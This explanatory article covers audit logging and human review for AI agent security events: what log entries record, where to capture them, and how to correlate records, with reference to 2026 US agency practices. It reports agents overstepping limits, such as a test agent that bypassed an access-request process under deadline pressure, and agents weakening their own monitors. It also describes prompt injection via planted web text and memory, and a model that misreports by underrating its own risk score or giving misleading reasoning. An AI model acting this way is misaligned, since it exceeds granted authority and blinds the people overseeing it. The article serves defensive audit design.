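# Audit logs and human review for AI agent security events

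## What an agent audit trail is and what it is for

An audit trail is a protected, time-ordered record from which others can establish who did what on a computer system, with what authority and with what result. Computer operators have kept such records since the mainframe era, at first mainly to bill their users. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling software tools in a loop, with little or no human input between steps. Because it may work unwatched for hours, anyone who later wants to know what it did, and who allowed it, has to rely on what the surrounding software recorded at the time. An agent audit trail is that record, provided it is complete and protected.

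### One coding task

A short invented example introduces most of the vocabulary. An engineer asks an AI agent to find and fix the cause of a test failure that occurs in the invoice-date function on the last day of February. The request goes first to the harness, the ordinary program around the model, which combines it with the company's standing instructions and a list of available tools to form the model's input. The model returns text that includes a tool call, which is a request to do something outside the model, in this case to run the test suite. The model cannot run anything itself, so the harness checks the command against the company's rules, runs it, and adds the output (one failure, with a line number) to the model's next input. The same cycle repeats to read the source file, make an edit, and so on, until the tests pass after a dozen tool calls. The agent then pushes its change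 to the shared code repository and writes a closing message that the bug is fixed.

Everything from the request to the closing message makes up one session, which is a single run of the agent on a single task. The transcript is the full text of the session in order, including instructions, model outputs, tool calls and results. Many models also write text while working towards an action, and if the company can obtain that text, it also has a reasoning trace.

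A log is any record that a program writes as it runs. A debugging trace is a log that engineers keep to repair the software. It may be very detailed, with a timing for every step, but the engineers are free to keep only one session in ten or delete every trace at the end of the week. An audit trail is for a reader who was not there and who may have reason to distrust the people and the software that produced it. That reader needs to know that no action is missing, that nobody has changed the entries since, and who authorised each action. *A Model of Security Monitoring* (Bishop, 1989) presents a formal model that separates logging, which records information, from auditing, which analyses it.

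So even a detailed transcript is at best a debugging trace if the agent can write to the folder where it is stored. The agent's closing message deserves particular caution. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion article by the co-founder of the security company Mitiga, advises treating an agent's account of itself as a claim and looking for evidence in the logs of the systems it acted on. In the coding task, the test program's output is the evidence that the tests pass, and the repository's own record is the evidence that the change arrived.

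### Security events, incidents and near-misses

Suppose the agent, while looking for the bug, opens a configuration file and finds the password to the live customer database. This is a security event, a recorded occurrence that relates to access, permissions, data exposure or the controls on the agent, whether or not it leads to harm. Most security events are harmless. If the agent then uses the password to look through real customers' invoices without authorisation, the event becomes an incident, because it broke a rule or control or caused harm. If the model outputs the database query but the session reaches its time limit before the harness runs it, the event is a near-miss, since an incident foreseeably could have happened but didn't.

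US agencies have given two of these words a narrower, official sense. On 16 October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA jointly issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with AI agents. According to The Vanguard USA, the practices are meant for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents, above all before release. The document writes "super intelligence" or SI instead of AI because a recent executive order directs agencies to do so, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.

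According to the National Law Review, an "SI control incident" occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These measures may be explicit or implicit, but the operator must have imposed them to define the scope of the task or to ensure human oversight. A control near-miss is an event that carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident but did not become one. The agencies' examples go beyond computer break-ins to include unauthorised payments, messages to outsiders and movement of physical machinery.

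The most important term is "uninstructed", which means that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the agent to take the action. This excludes prompt injection, in which an attacker plants an instruction in material that the agent will read. The agent in the coding task might open a documentation page for a date library where someone has hidden a sentence telling AI assistants to post the configuration file to a certain web address. The model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart, so it may comply. Under the October practices, an agent that complies is acting on the attacker's instructions. The definition also excludes the actions of a model with an intentional backdoor, which someone has altered to misbehave on cue.

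The line is sound because the computer system is the target in an ordinary cybersecurity incident, whereas the AI system is the source of a control incident. Raunak and Cihon (2026) had sketched a similar division for NIST in May in *AI Incident Management*, separating attacks on AI from harm caused by misuse or malfunction, and proposed separate guidance for each. The repairs also differ. The firm needs better filtering of what its agents read if a hidden sentence caused the incident, but it needs a different model or tighter permissions if the model searched through invoices unprompted.

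A log, however, has to cover both kinds, because nobody knows which kind is under way when the events are recorded. The tool call that posts the configuration file to an outside address looks the same whether a web page prompted it or the model did it unprompted. An investigator can tell the two cases apart only from the text the agent read beforehand. Applying the agencies' definition therefore requires a log that also holds evidence of the cases the definition excludes.

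The Mitiga co-founder goes further in TechRadar and calls the exclusion itself a blind spot. He estimates that about half of the incidents AI companies disclosed between July and October 2026 reached an outside party, such as the model-hosting company Hugging Face, and argues that it matters little to a victim who or what gave the order. This is a fair complaint about whom the document serves but a weaker one about the definition, because a narrow category does no damage until someone uses it to decide what to record.

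### Where security trails come from, and their three uses

The practice of reading audit records for security is usually traced to a consultant's report, James P. Anderson Co.'s *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980). The client already collected audit data from its mainframes, but only as a by-product of accounting, and the report judged that security trails in general were "rarely complete" and almost never suited to the needs of security officers. It proposed sorting the accounting records into sessions, working out what was normal for each user, and giving a security officer a list of the sessions that fell far outside that range. It also ranked the people such a list might catch by how hard they were to detect. The masquerader uses someone else's valid password. The legitimate user misuses their own access. The clandestine user seizes control of the machine and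 works below the level at which it writes its records, so the trail may contain no evidence of them.

Anderson was mainly interested in detection. Seven years later, the National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems* (1987), written for makers and users of US defence systems, added accountability. It required audit data detailed enough to trace an event to the individual or process that acted "or on whose behalf the actions were taken", wording that fits AI agents fairly well. A NIST bulletin (1997) then listed four objectives: individual accountability, reconstruction of events, intrusion detection and problem analysis. Engineers keep debugging traces for problem analysis. The other three objectives are the uses of an audit trail, and each has different requirements.

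Detecting an incident means noticing that a session went wrong, preferably while there is still time to stop it, so records must arrive quickly and in a form that software can sort. Reconstruction starts later, once somebody knows or suspects that there was an incident. Investigators then work out what happened, in what order and with what effect, so they need complete records, but speed hardly matters. CISA's logging guidance for federal agencies has much the same two goals, which Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* gives as near-real-time monitoring and the reconstruction of events after a compromise.

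To assign responsibility, investigators need to know whose instruction and whose permission led to the query, as well as the correct sequence of events. If the agent did read customers' invoices, responsibility could lie with the engineer who set the task, the administrator who left a password in a configuration file, the company that built the model, or perhaps a stranger who planted a sentence on a web page. The record must also be hard enough to alter that the people it implicates cannot easily dismiss it. The 1987 guide also lists deterrence as a purpose, since users who know of the trail may hesitate to misbehave. That still applies to the engineer, but because a language model has no job to lose, it is much less clear that the trail would deter one.

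Two NIST publications now contain most of this tradition. SP 800-53, a general catalogue of security controls, has a family of controls for audit and accountability, which covers what to log, what each record contains, who reviews it and how to protect it. SP 800-92, *Guide to Computer Security Log Management* (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2006), covers log management, which NIST's draft revision describes as generating, transmitting, storing, accessing and disposing of log data. Neither publication was originally written for AI agents. NIST slides (2026) describe supplements to SP 800-53 for AI systems, on the premise that the controls AI needs will largely resemble those for other software. In a November 2026 road map, NIST raised the possibility of adding material on AI telemetry and forensic evidence to SP 800-92 but set no deadline, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response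 Road Map*.

### Where an ordinary application log falls short

NIST's premise holds for much of the work. Accurate clocks, restricted access and safe storage matter for an agent's log as they do for a payroll system's. But a typical application log, with a line for each request and its outcome, is based on assumptions about software that are not true of agents.

Most programs do the same thing again when given the same input and starting state, so a record of the inputs and the code version is often enough to replay a fault. A language model usually draws each piece of text at random from a range of likely ones, and a single different word early on can lead to a different tool call and then to a quite different session. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in NIST's May 2026 workshop on AI incidents named this variation as an obstacle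 to forensic work. If the log holds only the engineer's request, running the task again may produce a session in which nothing goes wrong, which would prove nothing about the first one, so the trail has to record the actions themselves.

The agent in the coding task pushes its change with the engineer's own access token, so the repository's log records the change under the engineer's name. James P. Anderson Co. described the same problem with human intruders, where a computer cannot tell a masquerader with a valid identifier and password from the legitimate user. The report recommended looking for extra use, at odd hours or in odd quantities. That clue is weaker with agents, because an engineer may legitimately start one at midnight and let it read four hundred files. Agents may also act under identities that belong to no person. Saul (2026), who runs the incident response team for customers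 of Amazon's cloud business, advises firms to catalogue these identities in advance, including execution roles, service accounts, API keys (passwords for programs) and delegation tokens, which let one party act for another.

A single prompt also sets off many actions. The example firm, an invented company, runs 2,000 agent sessions a day with 50 tool calls each, or 100,000 tool calls a day. Ordinary application logs would record these as 100,000 separate lines, spread across the repository, the database and the mail server, with hundreds of sessions interleaved. The 1980 report treated the session as the natural unit of computer use, and its prototype reassembled each session by sorting the accounting records by user, job and time. This was possible because the mainframe had stamped its records with a job identifier. A database that receives a query from an agent gets no such identifier unless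 the harness sends one.

The last difficulty, which prompt injection exploits, is that the text an agent reads can change what it is trying to do. When an ordinary program fetches a web page, its log records the time, the address, a status code and the size of the reply. This is usually enough, because the words on the page do not change the program's task. If an agent's log recorded only these details, the entry for the poisoned documentation page would look exactly like the entry for a clean one. ExecutiveGov lists prompt injection and unauthorised agent actions among the things that conventional monitoring of networks, devices and identities may not capture. Japan's AI Safety Institute argues that existing incident-response frameworks do not deal adequately with decisions whose rationale nobody can observe. An organisation that cannot tell how far an incident reached may switch off far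 more than it needs to.

### Detail against review

Each of these shortfalls is a reason to record more, but the central tradeoff in designing a trail is that detail helps an investigator who already knows which session to open and burdens a reviewer who has to find that session among 2,000. A US defence requirement reproduced by STIG Viewer (2016) states that reconstruction fails without enough detail. Choosing in advance what to record is also risky. The National Computer Security Center warned that it is very hard to predict which events will matter later, and that the loss from not having recorded them is impossible to determine. Yet the same defence requirement tells organisations to consider limiting additional detail to what specific audit needs demand. Prompts and tool results may contain customers' data and passwords, so a fuller log is more dangerous if it leaks. It also takes longer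 to read. At ten seconds for each tool call, the example firm would need about 35 people reading for eight hours every day, without a pause, to glance at everything once. Firms will hand most of that reading to software, which brings a risk that *Paradigms for the Reduction of Audit Trails* (Wetmore, 1993) had already identified in early intrusion-detection packages. Their developers expected security officers to check the packages' conclusions against the logs, but in practice most administrators relied on the conclusions alone.

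## Deciding what each log entry records

A firm can predict most of what an investigator will want to know about a session that goes wrong, even though it cannot predict which session that will be. Suppose the agent in the coding task opened the configuration file containing the password to the live customer database, and somebody notices a week later. The investigator will ask which agent did this, who it was working for, what permissions it had, what it had read before, what it tried to do, who or what allowed it, and what changed. Each answer depends on a few fields, the labelled pieces of information in a log entry. The software usually has to record them at a particular moment or lose them.

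| Question | Fields that answer it | Events that supply them |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent acted? | Agent identifier, software version, model version, session identifier | Session start, model call |
| For whom? | Person or business function that started the task, parent session | Session start, delegation |
| With what permissions? | Credential used, what it covers, when it expires | Session start, authorization decision |
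| What had it read? | Source and time of each piece of text in its input, with a copy or a pointer to one | Model call, outside content, memory |
| What did it try to do? | Tool, exact arguments, target | Tool request |
| Who or what allowed it? | Decision, the rule or person behind it, the reason for a refusal | Authorization decision, human approval |
| What changed? | Result, and the receiving system's own identifier for the change | Tool result |

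Every entry needs a timestamp and a unique identifier so that investigators can order entries and cross-reference them.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) gives much the same list, based on research on permissions. It describes a tool call by the chain of people and agents behind it, the operation, its target, its arguments, the scope of the delegated permission, the time and session, and the evidence of where the relevant content came from. This describes a request just before a decision is made, so an audit trail must also record the decision and the effect. The review also treats reading as an action that needs permission, which fits this case because opening the file exposed the password without changing anything.

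### Events from start to termination

The session-start entry records the model version, full instructions, available tools and permissions in force, which apply to everything that follows. Developers may replace an agent's model without changing the agent's name, so the name alone does not identify which model acted.

The exact instructions matter because the US agencies' definition of a control incident depends on what the operator told the agent to do. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) advises operators to give agents instructions that clearly identify the task's scope and any restrictions, and the log is the natural place to keep a copy. TechRadar describes incidents at the AI company Anthropic in which a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left test machines connected to the live internet, while the models' instructions described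 an offline simulation. An investigator with only the network records would see a model attacking real companies for no apparent reason. The instructions would show that the model had been told it was in a simulation, which changes the explanation and the fix but doesn't reduce the harm.

Each model call sends the model everything accumulated in the session so far. If every tool result in a session of 50 tool calls is one page long, the inputs add up to 1,275 pages, although only 50 of those pages are different. The log only needs to store each page once, as long as each model-call entry lists the pieces its input contained. The list is useful in long sessions because many harnesses drop or summarise old text when the input grows too large. An agent may read a warning in the first minute and no longer have it in its input when it acts in the third hour.

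A tool call should produce separate entries for the request, the authorization decision and the result, because a session can stop after any of them. A dangerous request without a result may be a near-miss, and a log of completed actions would not contain it. Refusals belong in the log for the same reason. The Biometric Update opinion article *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test agent that was supposed to file requests for access to company systems. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was away and that the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the agent skipped the request form and tried to change the permission directly. If the system had blocked the attempt and logged only successes, the log would have looked the same as if the agent had never tried.

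*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed common format for agent logs, requires software to write the entry for a refusal before the action would have run. An entry written afterwards may be accurate, but it cannot prove that the software checked the request before the action could run.

Recording a tool result only as "completed" gives an investigator too little information. When the agent pushes its code, an entry that includes the identifier the repository assigns to the change lets an investigator find that change in the repository's own log. For a database query, the number of rows returned distinguishes a test lookup from a copy of the whole customer table. Once the harness returns the configuration file, the password in it is part of the agent's input, and any later tool call could send it somewhere.

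When outside text enters an agent's input, the log entry should record the text's address, the time, the tool call that fetched it, and a copy of the text or a pointer to one. An address alone is weak evidence because the owner of a web page can change the page the next day. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, NIST's project on agent identity includes recording where user prompts and data sources came from (their provenance). This is partly for prevention, since the same information can help decide whether to allow an action.

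Surapani and colleagues draw two separate graphs. One traces who holds authority and who passed it to whom, and the other traces where content came from and where it can flow. An email inbox belongs in both, since the agent needs permission to open it and may find an attacker's instructions inside. If a log covers only the first graph, reviewers can confirm that the agent was allowed to read the inbox but may not be able to explain what it did next.

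Some agents save notes, usually called memory, for later sessions to load. If an agent reads a sentence planted on a web page and saves it on Monday, that note can lead to an action on Thursday in a session that never opened the page. The log entry for a memory write should hold the text, the session that wrote it and the sources it drew on, and each later session that loads the note should record the identifier of that write. Otherwise an investigator can't trace the action back past the start of Thursday's session.

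A log entry for a human approval should record what the person approved, as well as who approved it. In the Biometric Update article, a hypothetical employee called Emily asks an assistant for access to a dashboard. When she confirms, the software records the agent, her account, the dashboard and the single permitted action, which is to submit one request for viewing access. The article argues that the record should also include what she saw on the screen. This is a good rule, because an engineer who approved "update the settings" has not approved every change the agent then made. If the agent can press the approval button itself, the record doesn't show that a person approved anything, so for riskier requests the article recommends a confirmation that the agent cannot produce, such as a physical tap on a security device.

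A change to logging or monitoring should produce an entry with the old setting, the new setting, and who or what made the change. One of the ten October practices concerns validating and securing monitors, and TechRadar notes that agents have weakened their own monitors. Administrators also reduce logging for innocent reasons, such as cost. Without an entry for the change, an hour with no recorded refusals could mean either that the agent behaved well or that refusals weren't being logged.

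The termination entry records whether the session ended because the agent finished, reached a time limit, crashed or was stopped by a person. It should also list anything still running, such as a sub-agent or a background program, and any credential that remains valid. Without a termination entry, the investigator cannot tell whether the session ended or continued after logging stopped.

For the example firm, these rules produce about 406,000 entries a day. The requests, decisions and results of its 100,000 tool calls account for 300,000. Model calls add 102,000, assuming one before each tool call and one for each closing message, and starts and terminations add 4,000. Nobody will read the entries in that form. If the three entries for a tool call share a request identifier, software can join them into one line, so splitting the call adds very little work for a reviewer.

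### Tracing an action back to a person

When an agent uses an employee's login, as in the coding task, the log names only the employee. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* explains that such an entry doesn't show whether the employee acted, an agent acted for the employee, or the agent took an unexpected route to finish its task. NIST wrote in August 2026 that many of the identity problems with agents "have plagued identity management systems for decades".

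In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, says an agent should always have its own identity. If it is working for one person, each request should also carry that person's identity, the agent should be able to do only what both it and the person are allowed to do, and the logs should show both names. For example, an agent that changes a firm's servers at an engineer's request would use both identities, while one that sorts support tickets for the whole business would use only its own, since it belongs to no particular employee.

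The ticket-sorting agent doesn't act for a particular person in any single session, but the log can still name the person responsible for the agent in general. TechRadar recommends an inventory that lists the owner, access and model of every agent. Thakker also warns about proxies, which are programs that attach a credential to an agent's request so that the agent never holds it. This protects the credential, but if the proxy uses one shared credential for every agent, the agents look identical in the logs of the systems they reach.

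OAuth, a widely used family of standards for giving a program limited access on a user's behalf, already has a way to carry both names. The Biometric Update article on Emily points to an extension called Token Exchange, which lets the agent act for Emily under its own identity. Both identities are recorded, so the receiving application can tell the agent's request from hers. Another extension, Rich Authorization Requests, lets a program request permission for one action on one resource instead of broad access. A log entry can then contain that specific permission, which is much easier to compare with what the agent did.

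*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on 27 October 2026, sets out NIST's own recommendations. According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the ten tenets treat each agent as an accountable identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. The agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should be involved when the stakes are higher. Its permissions should be kept separate from its decisions about what to attempt. Its actions should be recorded in a tamper-evident log that it cannot alter.

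These tenets are about identity systems, but nearly all of them imply something to record. Distinct identity and traceability require an agent identifier and the identity of the person who started the task. Temporary access requires an expiry time. Separating permission from attempt requires different entries for the request and the decision, because an entry that holds only the outcome merges the two. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. Co-author Ryan Galluzzo described the baseline at a conference as identifying agents, distinguishing them from people and establishing the delegation. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* adds that the market still has to work out what evidence to require and when.

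A request is harder to trace when one agent delegates work to another. Suppose the engineer's agent starts a sub-agent, a second agent with a narrower task, to find out where the failing test gets its settings. The engineer's request opened session s-1. When the main agent delegates, the harness opens session s-2, enters s-1 in its parent field, and records the instruction that the main agent passed on. If the sub-agent opens the configuration file, the investigator can start from that log entry, read its session identifier, s-2, and look up the parent session, s-1, which starts with the engineer's name and original request. With five levels of sub-agents, the search works the same way but takes more steps.

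The harness should also record which permissions the main agent passed down. Permissions ought to shrink or stay the same at each step, and an investigator can check this only by comparing the main agent's permissions with those it passed down. Surapani and colleagues note that delegation can also branch and merge, as when two agents contribute to a task that a third carries out. A format that allows only one parent would omit one of the contributors, so the parent field should accept a list.

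### One record with fields missing

The invented entry below records the sub-agent reading the credentials file. It combines the request, the decision and the result to save space.

```
{
  "event_id":       "e-31",
  "time":           "2026-12-07T09:14:32.118Z",
  "session_id":     "s-2",
  "parent_session": "s-1",
  "started_by":     "engineer-214",
  "agent_id":       "settings-finder",
  "model":          "model-a-2026-11",
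  "permission":     "read repository, expires 10:00",
  "inputs":         ["e-12", "e-27"],
  "tool":           "read_file",
  "target":         "config/live-database.env",
  "decision":       "allowed",
  "decided_by":     "gateway rule 14",
  "result":         "completed, 38 lines",
  "content_ref":    "vault-9f2c"
}
```

The two entries under "inputs" are the test output and a documentation page that the sub-agent had read. The last field points to a copy of the file in separate, restricted storage, because repeating the password in the log would spread it further. The table lists the consequence of omitting each field from the whole trail.

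| Missing field | What the investigator cannot establish |
|---|---|
| time | Whether a suspicious login to the database came before or after the agent read the password |
| parent_session | Which of the engineer's sessions sent the sub-agent, and why |
| started_by | Who set the task |
| agent_id | Which agent to suspend, if several run on the same model |
| model | Whether other agents on the same model version need checking |
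| permission | Whether the agent used access someone had given it or found a gap in the controls |
| inputs | Whether a planted instruction preceded the read |
| target | Whether the file was sensitive at all |
| decided_by | Which rule or person let the request through |
| result | Whether the password reached the agent, and so whether to replace it |
| content_ref | What the file contained then, if someone has edited it since |

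Without the target, the entry looks the same as thousands of harmless file reads. No automated rule could pick it out, so the firm might never start an investigation. The list of inputs helps little with detection, and nobody will ever consult it for nearly all of the day's 2,000 sessions. But an investigator needs it to tell whether the agent acted because of prompt injection or without any instruction.

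Most of the fields are only a few characters long, so leaving them out saves almost no space. The copies of text that "inputs" and "content_ref" point to take up most of the space and carry most of the risk. A firm that wants a smaller log should start by keeping those copies for less time, rather than by deleting fields. Some fields repeat information from the session-start entry, which takes little space and means a single entry still makes sense if the start of the session is missing.

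### Existing formats compared

Sharif's draft is meant to make such records uniform across products, and in particular to meet the EU AI Act's requirement that high-risk systems record events automatically. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols. The second version, dated 19 August 2026, is marked as intended for the standards track, but that is only an aim. The draft has one author, from the company CyberSecAI, and expires on 19 February 2027 unless it is replaced first. It carries the IETF's usual notice to cite it only as work in progress.

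The draft makes twelve fields mandatory. Four establish an entry's place in the log: its identifier, the time, the previous entry's identifier, and a hash of the previous entry (a short fingerprint that helps reveal later alteration). The other eight record the agent, its software version, the session, the type of action, its details, its outcome, a trust level, and whether the software wrote the entry before, during or after the action.

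The last of these fields prevents a misunderstanding about what "success" means. In an entry written before the action, it means that a check allowed the action to proceed, while in an entry written afterwards, it means that the action worked. An investigator who saw only "success" next to the credentials file would not know whether the agent had read the file or only received permission to open it.

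For an attempt to open the credentials file, the mandatory fields identify the agent and can also identify the attempted action and its outcome, but they don't include the person who started the task. The agent's software version is mandatory, while the model's name is optional. The trust level grades how well the agent has proved its identity, from no verification to full mutual authentication with continuous monitoring. It doesn't record permissions, so an agent with the highest level could still have no legitimate reason to open the file. The mandatory "parent" identifier points to the preceding entry in the same session, so it doesn't connect a sub-agent to the session that started it.

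The draft format is weakest at recording what the agent had read. For privacy, it keeps raw personal data out of the records and offers optional hashes of inputs and outputs instead. If the investigator already has a copy of the documentation page, a hash can confirm that it matches what the agent received, but nobody can recover the page from the hash. If an attacker planted a sentence in the page and removed it an hour later, the log would hold only a hash of text that no longer exists. A firm using the format therefore needs to store the text separately, at least for a while.

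The draft says that its mandatory fields are minimal by design, so that firms can adopt it gradually, and a firm may put the missing information in the action's details. Some of its optional fields are very useful. The draft lists standard codes for refusals, including one for an agent that lacks the required permission, and has a field for the component that wrote the entry. When a person overrides the agent, another field holds a reason and the action the agent would have taken. However, the draft's initial list of seven action types has no separate type for outside content, memory writes or changes to monitoring. For high-risk systems, the draft requires an entry before any action that modifies an outside system, but this rule would not cover reading a password.

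OpenTelemetry is an open-source standard for the traces that engineers already collect for debugging. It records an identifier for each operation, for the operation that called it, and for the whole trace, so it handles sub-agents well. Its conventions for generative AI add standard names for things such as the model, the tool and the amount of text processed. A firm still has to decide whether to capture the content of prompts and results, and it will probably need to add its own fields for approvals and permissions.

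AgentTrace, a research framework, divides an agent's records into three surfaces. The operational surface covers the steps the software ran, the cognitive surface covers prompts, outputs and reasoning, and the contextual surface covers exchanges with outside systems. An investigator should not give all three the same weight, because the model itself generated much of the cognitive surface.

### What a reasoning trace can show

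The other fields record little about why an agent acted. If the sub-agent planned to ask the engineer for a test password and then dropped the idea, no tool request would show it. A reasoning trace might, and it might also show how the model divided up its task or include a remark about a sentence on a web page. On this view, developers should log reasoning traces, including rejected plans, along with the tool calls. An investigator would want to read them when deciding whether an action was uninstructed.

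The model wrote this evidence about itself, so TechRadar's caution about closing messages also applies here. A model can write a sensible explanation that leaves out the deciding factor in its choice, and the harness does not ensure that the explanation matches the computation that produced the tool call. A planted instruction could even include an innocent explanation for the model to repeat.

An investigator can use the trace to find evidence without treating the trace itself as proof. Suppose the sub-agent's trace contains a claim that the documentation page requires users to upload their settings file. The investigator can look for that requirement in the stored copy of the page. If it is there, prompt injection becomes a strong hypothesis, supported by evidence independent of anything the model wrote. If it is missing, either the model made it up or the stored copy differs from what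 the model received, and both are worth knowing. In either case, the trace has saved the investigator hours of reading.

Suppose the reasoning trace contains only a remark about checking the date format, and the agent then opens the password file and queries the customer database. Stated good intentions and omissions in a reasoning trace are both very weak evidence, so this trace doesn't establish that the purpose was innocent or that the documentation page had no influence.

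Like reasoning text, a tool request is text that the model wrote, but the harness acts on it. The request is therefore the attempted action itself, and an investigator can compare it with the result and with the receiving system's log. There is often nothing to compare reasoning text with, though it does reliably show that the model produced certain words at a certain point. If the agent wrote in its reasoning that the file held live customer credentials and then used them, the investigator knows that this information was already in the session, which makes it harder to explain the query as a confusion between the test database and the live one.

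Some model providers return only a summary of the reasoning, so investigators can't read the original trace. A trace may also repeat a password that the firm kept out of its other log fields. A firm that can obtain traces should still generally log them, in a separate field that is labeled as written by the model and marked as complete or summarized.

The same labelling should apply wherever an agent describes its own conduct. Sharif's draft, for example, has an optional score between 0 and 1 for the agent's own assessment of an action's risk. If the example firm sorted its 2,000 daily sessions by that score to choose which ones a person should read, an agent that rated its look at the password file as 0.1 would move its own session towards the bottom of the list.

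## Choosing where to capture the records

An agent's low risk score for its own actions does little damage if reviewers can check it against records that the agent didn't write. Those records come from capture points, the places where software records an action. A firm can choose among six: the model provider, the harness, the tool gateway, the host operating system, the network exit and the system acted on. None of them records a whole action, and an agent could interfere with some much more easily than others.

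### One upload at six capture points

Suppose the engineer asks the agent in the coding task to send its test report to a supplier. The agent runs a script that should pack only the report into an archive, report.zip, but the script packs the whole project folder, including the configuration file with the live database password. The agent then makes a tool call to upload the archive to an outside file-sharing service.

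The model provider runs the model, so its servers handle all the text going in and out. Its record contains the request to upload report.zip, but doesn't show whether the upload happened until the harness sends back the result with the next model call. The provider controls this record and may give the firm only part of it. The agent has no access to the provider's logs, although the model wrote much of the text in them. If the agent calls another company's model, that call won't appear in the provider's logs.

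The harness usually has the fullest record of the session because it assembles every input and receives every request and result. In this case, it logs the command that started the packing script and the later upload request. It doesn't log what the script did, so its record doesn't show that the password file went into the archive. The firm controls the harness unless it bought the agent as a hosted service, in which case the vendor does. The harness log is also the most exposed of the six when the harness runs on the same machine and under the same user account as the agent's commands.

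A tool gateway is a separate program that receives tool calls from the harness, checks them against the firm's rules and forwards the ones it allows. Its log shows the upload request, the rule that permitted it and the credential the gateway used. It has no entry for the packing script, which ran directly on the machine. If the security team runs the gateway elsewhere, the agent can influence the log only through what it puts in its requests, such as a harmless-looking file name. Goli (2026) argues in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI* that a policy layer outside the model should make and record each authorization decision.

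The host is the computer that runs the commands. Its operating system can record which programs start, which files they open and which connections they make. Of the six records, only this one shows the packing script opening the configuration file. It doesn't show why, and the relevant line may be among thousands of others from the same test run. Whoever owns the machine controls the record. An agent with administrator rights could turn off host logging, so the machine should send each new entry to another system immediately.

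A log at the network exit, where traffic leaves the firm, records that 4.3 megabytes went to the file-sharing service, but encryption normally hides the archive's name and contents. The firm's network team controls this log, and the agent usually can't edit it. However, traffic that leaves by another route, such as an engineer's home connection, produces no entry.

The system acted on is the file-sharing service. Its record shows that the archive arrived and may show who downloaded it, but doesn't include the engineer's request or anything the agent did before the archive arrived. The service's owner controls the record, so the firm may have to ask for it. The agent doesn't write this record, but with enough access to the service it could delete entries or change the content they describe.

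Now suppose the gateway's log shows one upload for the session but the service's log shows two. Each log looks normal by itself. The investigator checks the host log and finds that the packing script also sent a copy of the archive straight to the service, using a login saved on the machine. The firm has found a route around its gateway, and other scripts may use it too.

If instead the gateway records an upload and the service does not, the upload may have failed, someone may have deleted the service's entry, or the archive may have gone somewhere else. Some mismatches are harmless. For example, if the connection drops and the upload program retries, a single request produces two connections at the network exit.

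### Matching records of the same action

To compare records, an investigator first has to know that they describe the same action. Matching them is known as correlation. The six records of the approved upload might look like this:

| Capture point | Time on its clock | What identifies the source |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | 09:20:58 | The firm's account |
| Harness | 09:21:00 | Session s-1, request e-58 |
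| Tool gateway | 09:21:01 | Session s-1, request e-58 |
| Host | 09:20:22 | Process 4417, user account "agent-runner" |
| Network exit | 09:21:02 | The machine's network address |
| File-sharing service | 09:21:04 | An access token |

The harness and gateway entries are easy to match because the harness created the identifier e-58 and passed it to the gateway. The harness could also attach e-58 to each program it starts, so that the host log includes it. For model calls, it could save any identifier the provider returns. The gateway can also send e-58 to the file-sharing service, but an outside service may not record it.

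The host's clock is 40 seconds slow, so the table shows the host uploading the archive before the gateway gave permission. An investigator who trusted those times might accuse the agent of bypassing the check. All of the firm's machines should therefore set their clocks from the same source. The system that collects the logs should also add its own time of receipt to each entry, which makes a wrong clock much easier to spot. Help Net Security reports that CISA's August 2026 logging guidance includes unreliable timestamps among the faults that can make a fully connected log source useless in an incident, along with late data, missing details and summaries that leave out what an analyst needs.

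Timestamps are a poor substitute for a shared identifier even when the clocks are nearly right. The example firm's agents make 100,000 tool calls a day, or just over one per second if they work around the clock. If a clock could be wrong by 40 seconds in either direction, the investigator has to search an 80-second window, which contains about 93 tool calls at that rate. Agents also work in bursts. SC Media notes that they can make hundreds of calls to other programs within seconds, so a one-second error could put many of those calls in the wrong order.

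The file-sharing service received only an access token, a string of characters that lets whoever holds it use an account. If the gateway issues a new token for each session and records which session received it, the investigator can look up the token and find s-1. The gateway should store a hash of the token so that anyone who steals the log can't use the token. If every agent uses the same token, the service's log identifies the firm but not the session. The investigator then has to compare times and file sizes, and may never be certain which session it was.

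SC Media recommends tracing credentials back to a person. To test this, it suggests choosing any credential in use and checking whether the firm can produce the whole chain of delegation within two minutes. A firm that can't may suspend the wrong identity during an incident while the agent keeps running.

An outside organisation usually can't do this lookup, because it doesn't have the records that link a token or an address to a session. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion into its systems on 16 July 2026, and Goli reports that OpenAI linked its own agents to the intrusion on 20 July. A victim can use its own logs to establish that an intrusion happened well before anyone identifies an agent as the source.

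Firms often combine all these records in a SIEM (security information and event management) platform, which collects and searches security logs. SC Media advises sending agent records to the platform that analysts already use, since a second system may become a console "nobody watches". CISA's guidance warns that the platform shouldn't hold the only lasting copy. If the platform drops a field such as e-58 while importing an entry, the firm needs the original to recover it.

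### The October 2026 practices

NIST, NSA and CISA group their ten practices into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The monitoring guidance is under "detect" and most of the logging guidance is under "respond", but some of the "prepare" steps determine whether there will be anything useful to log.

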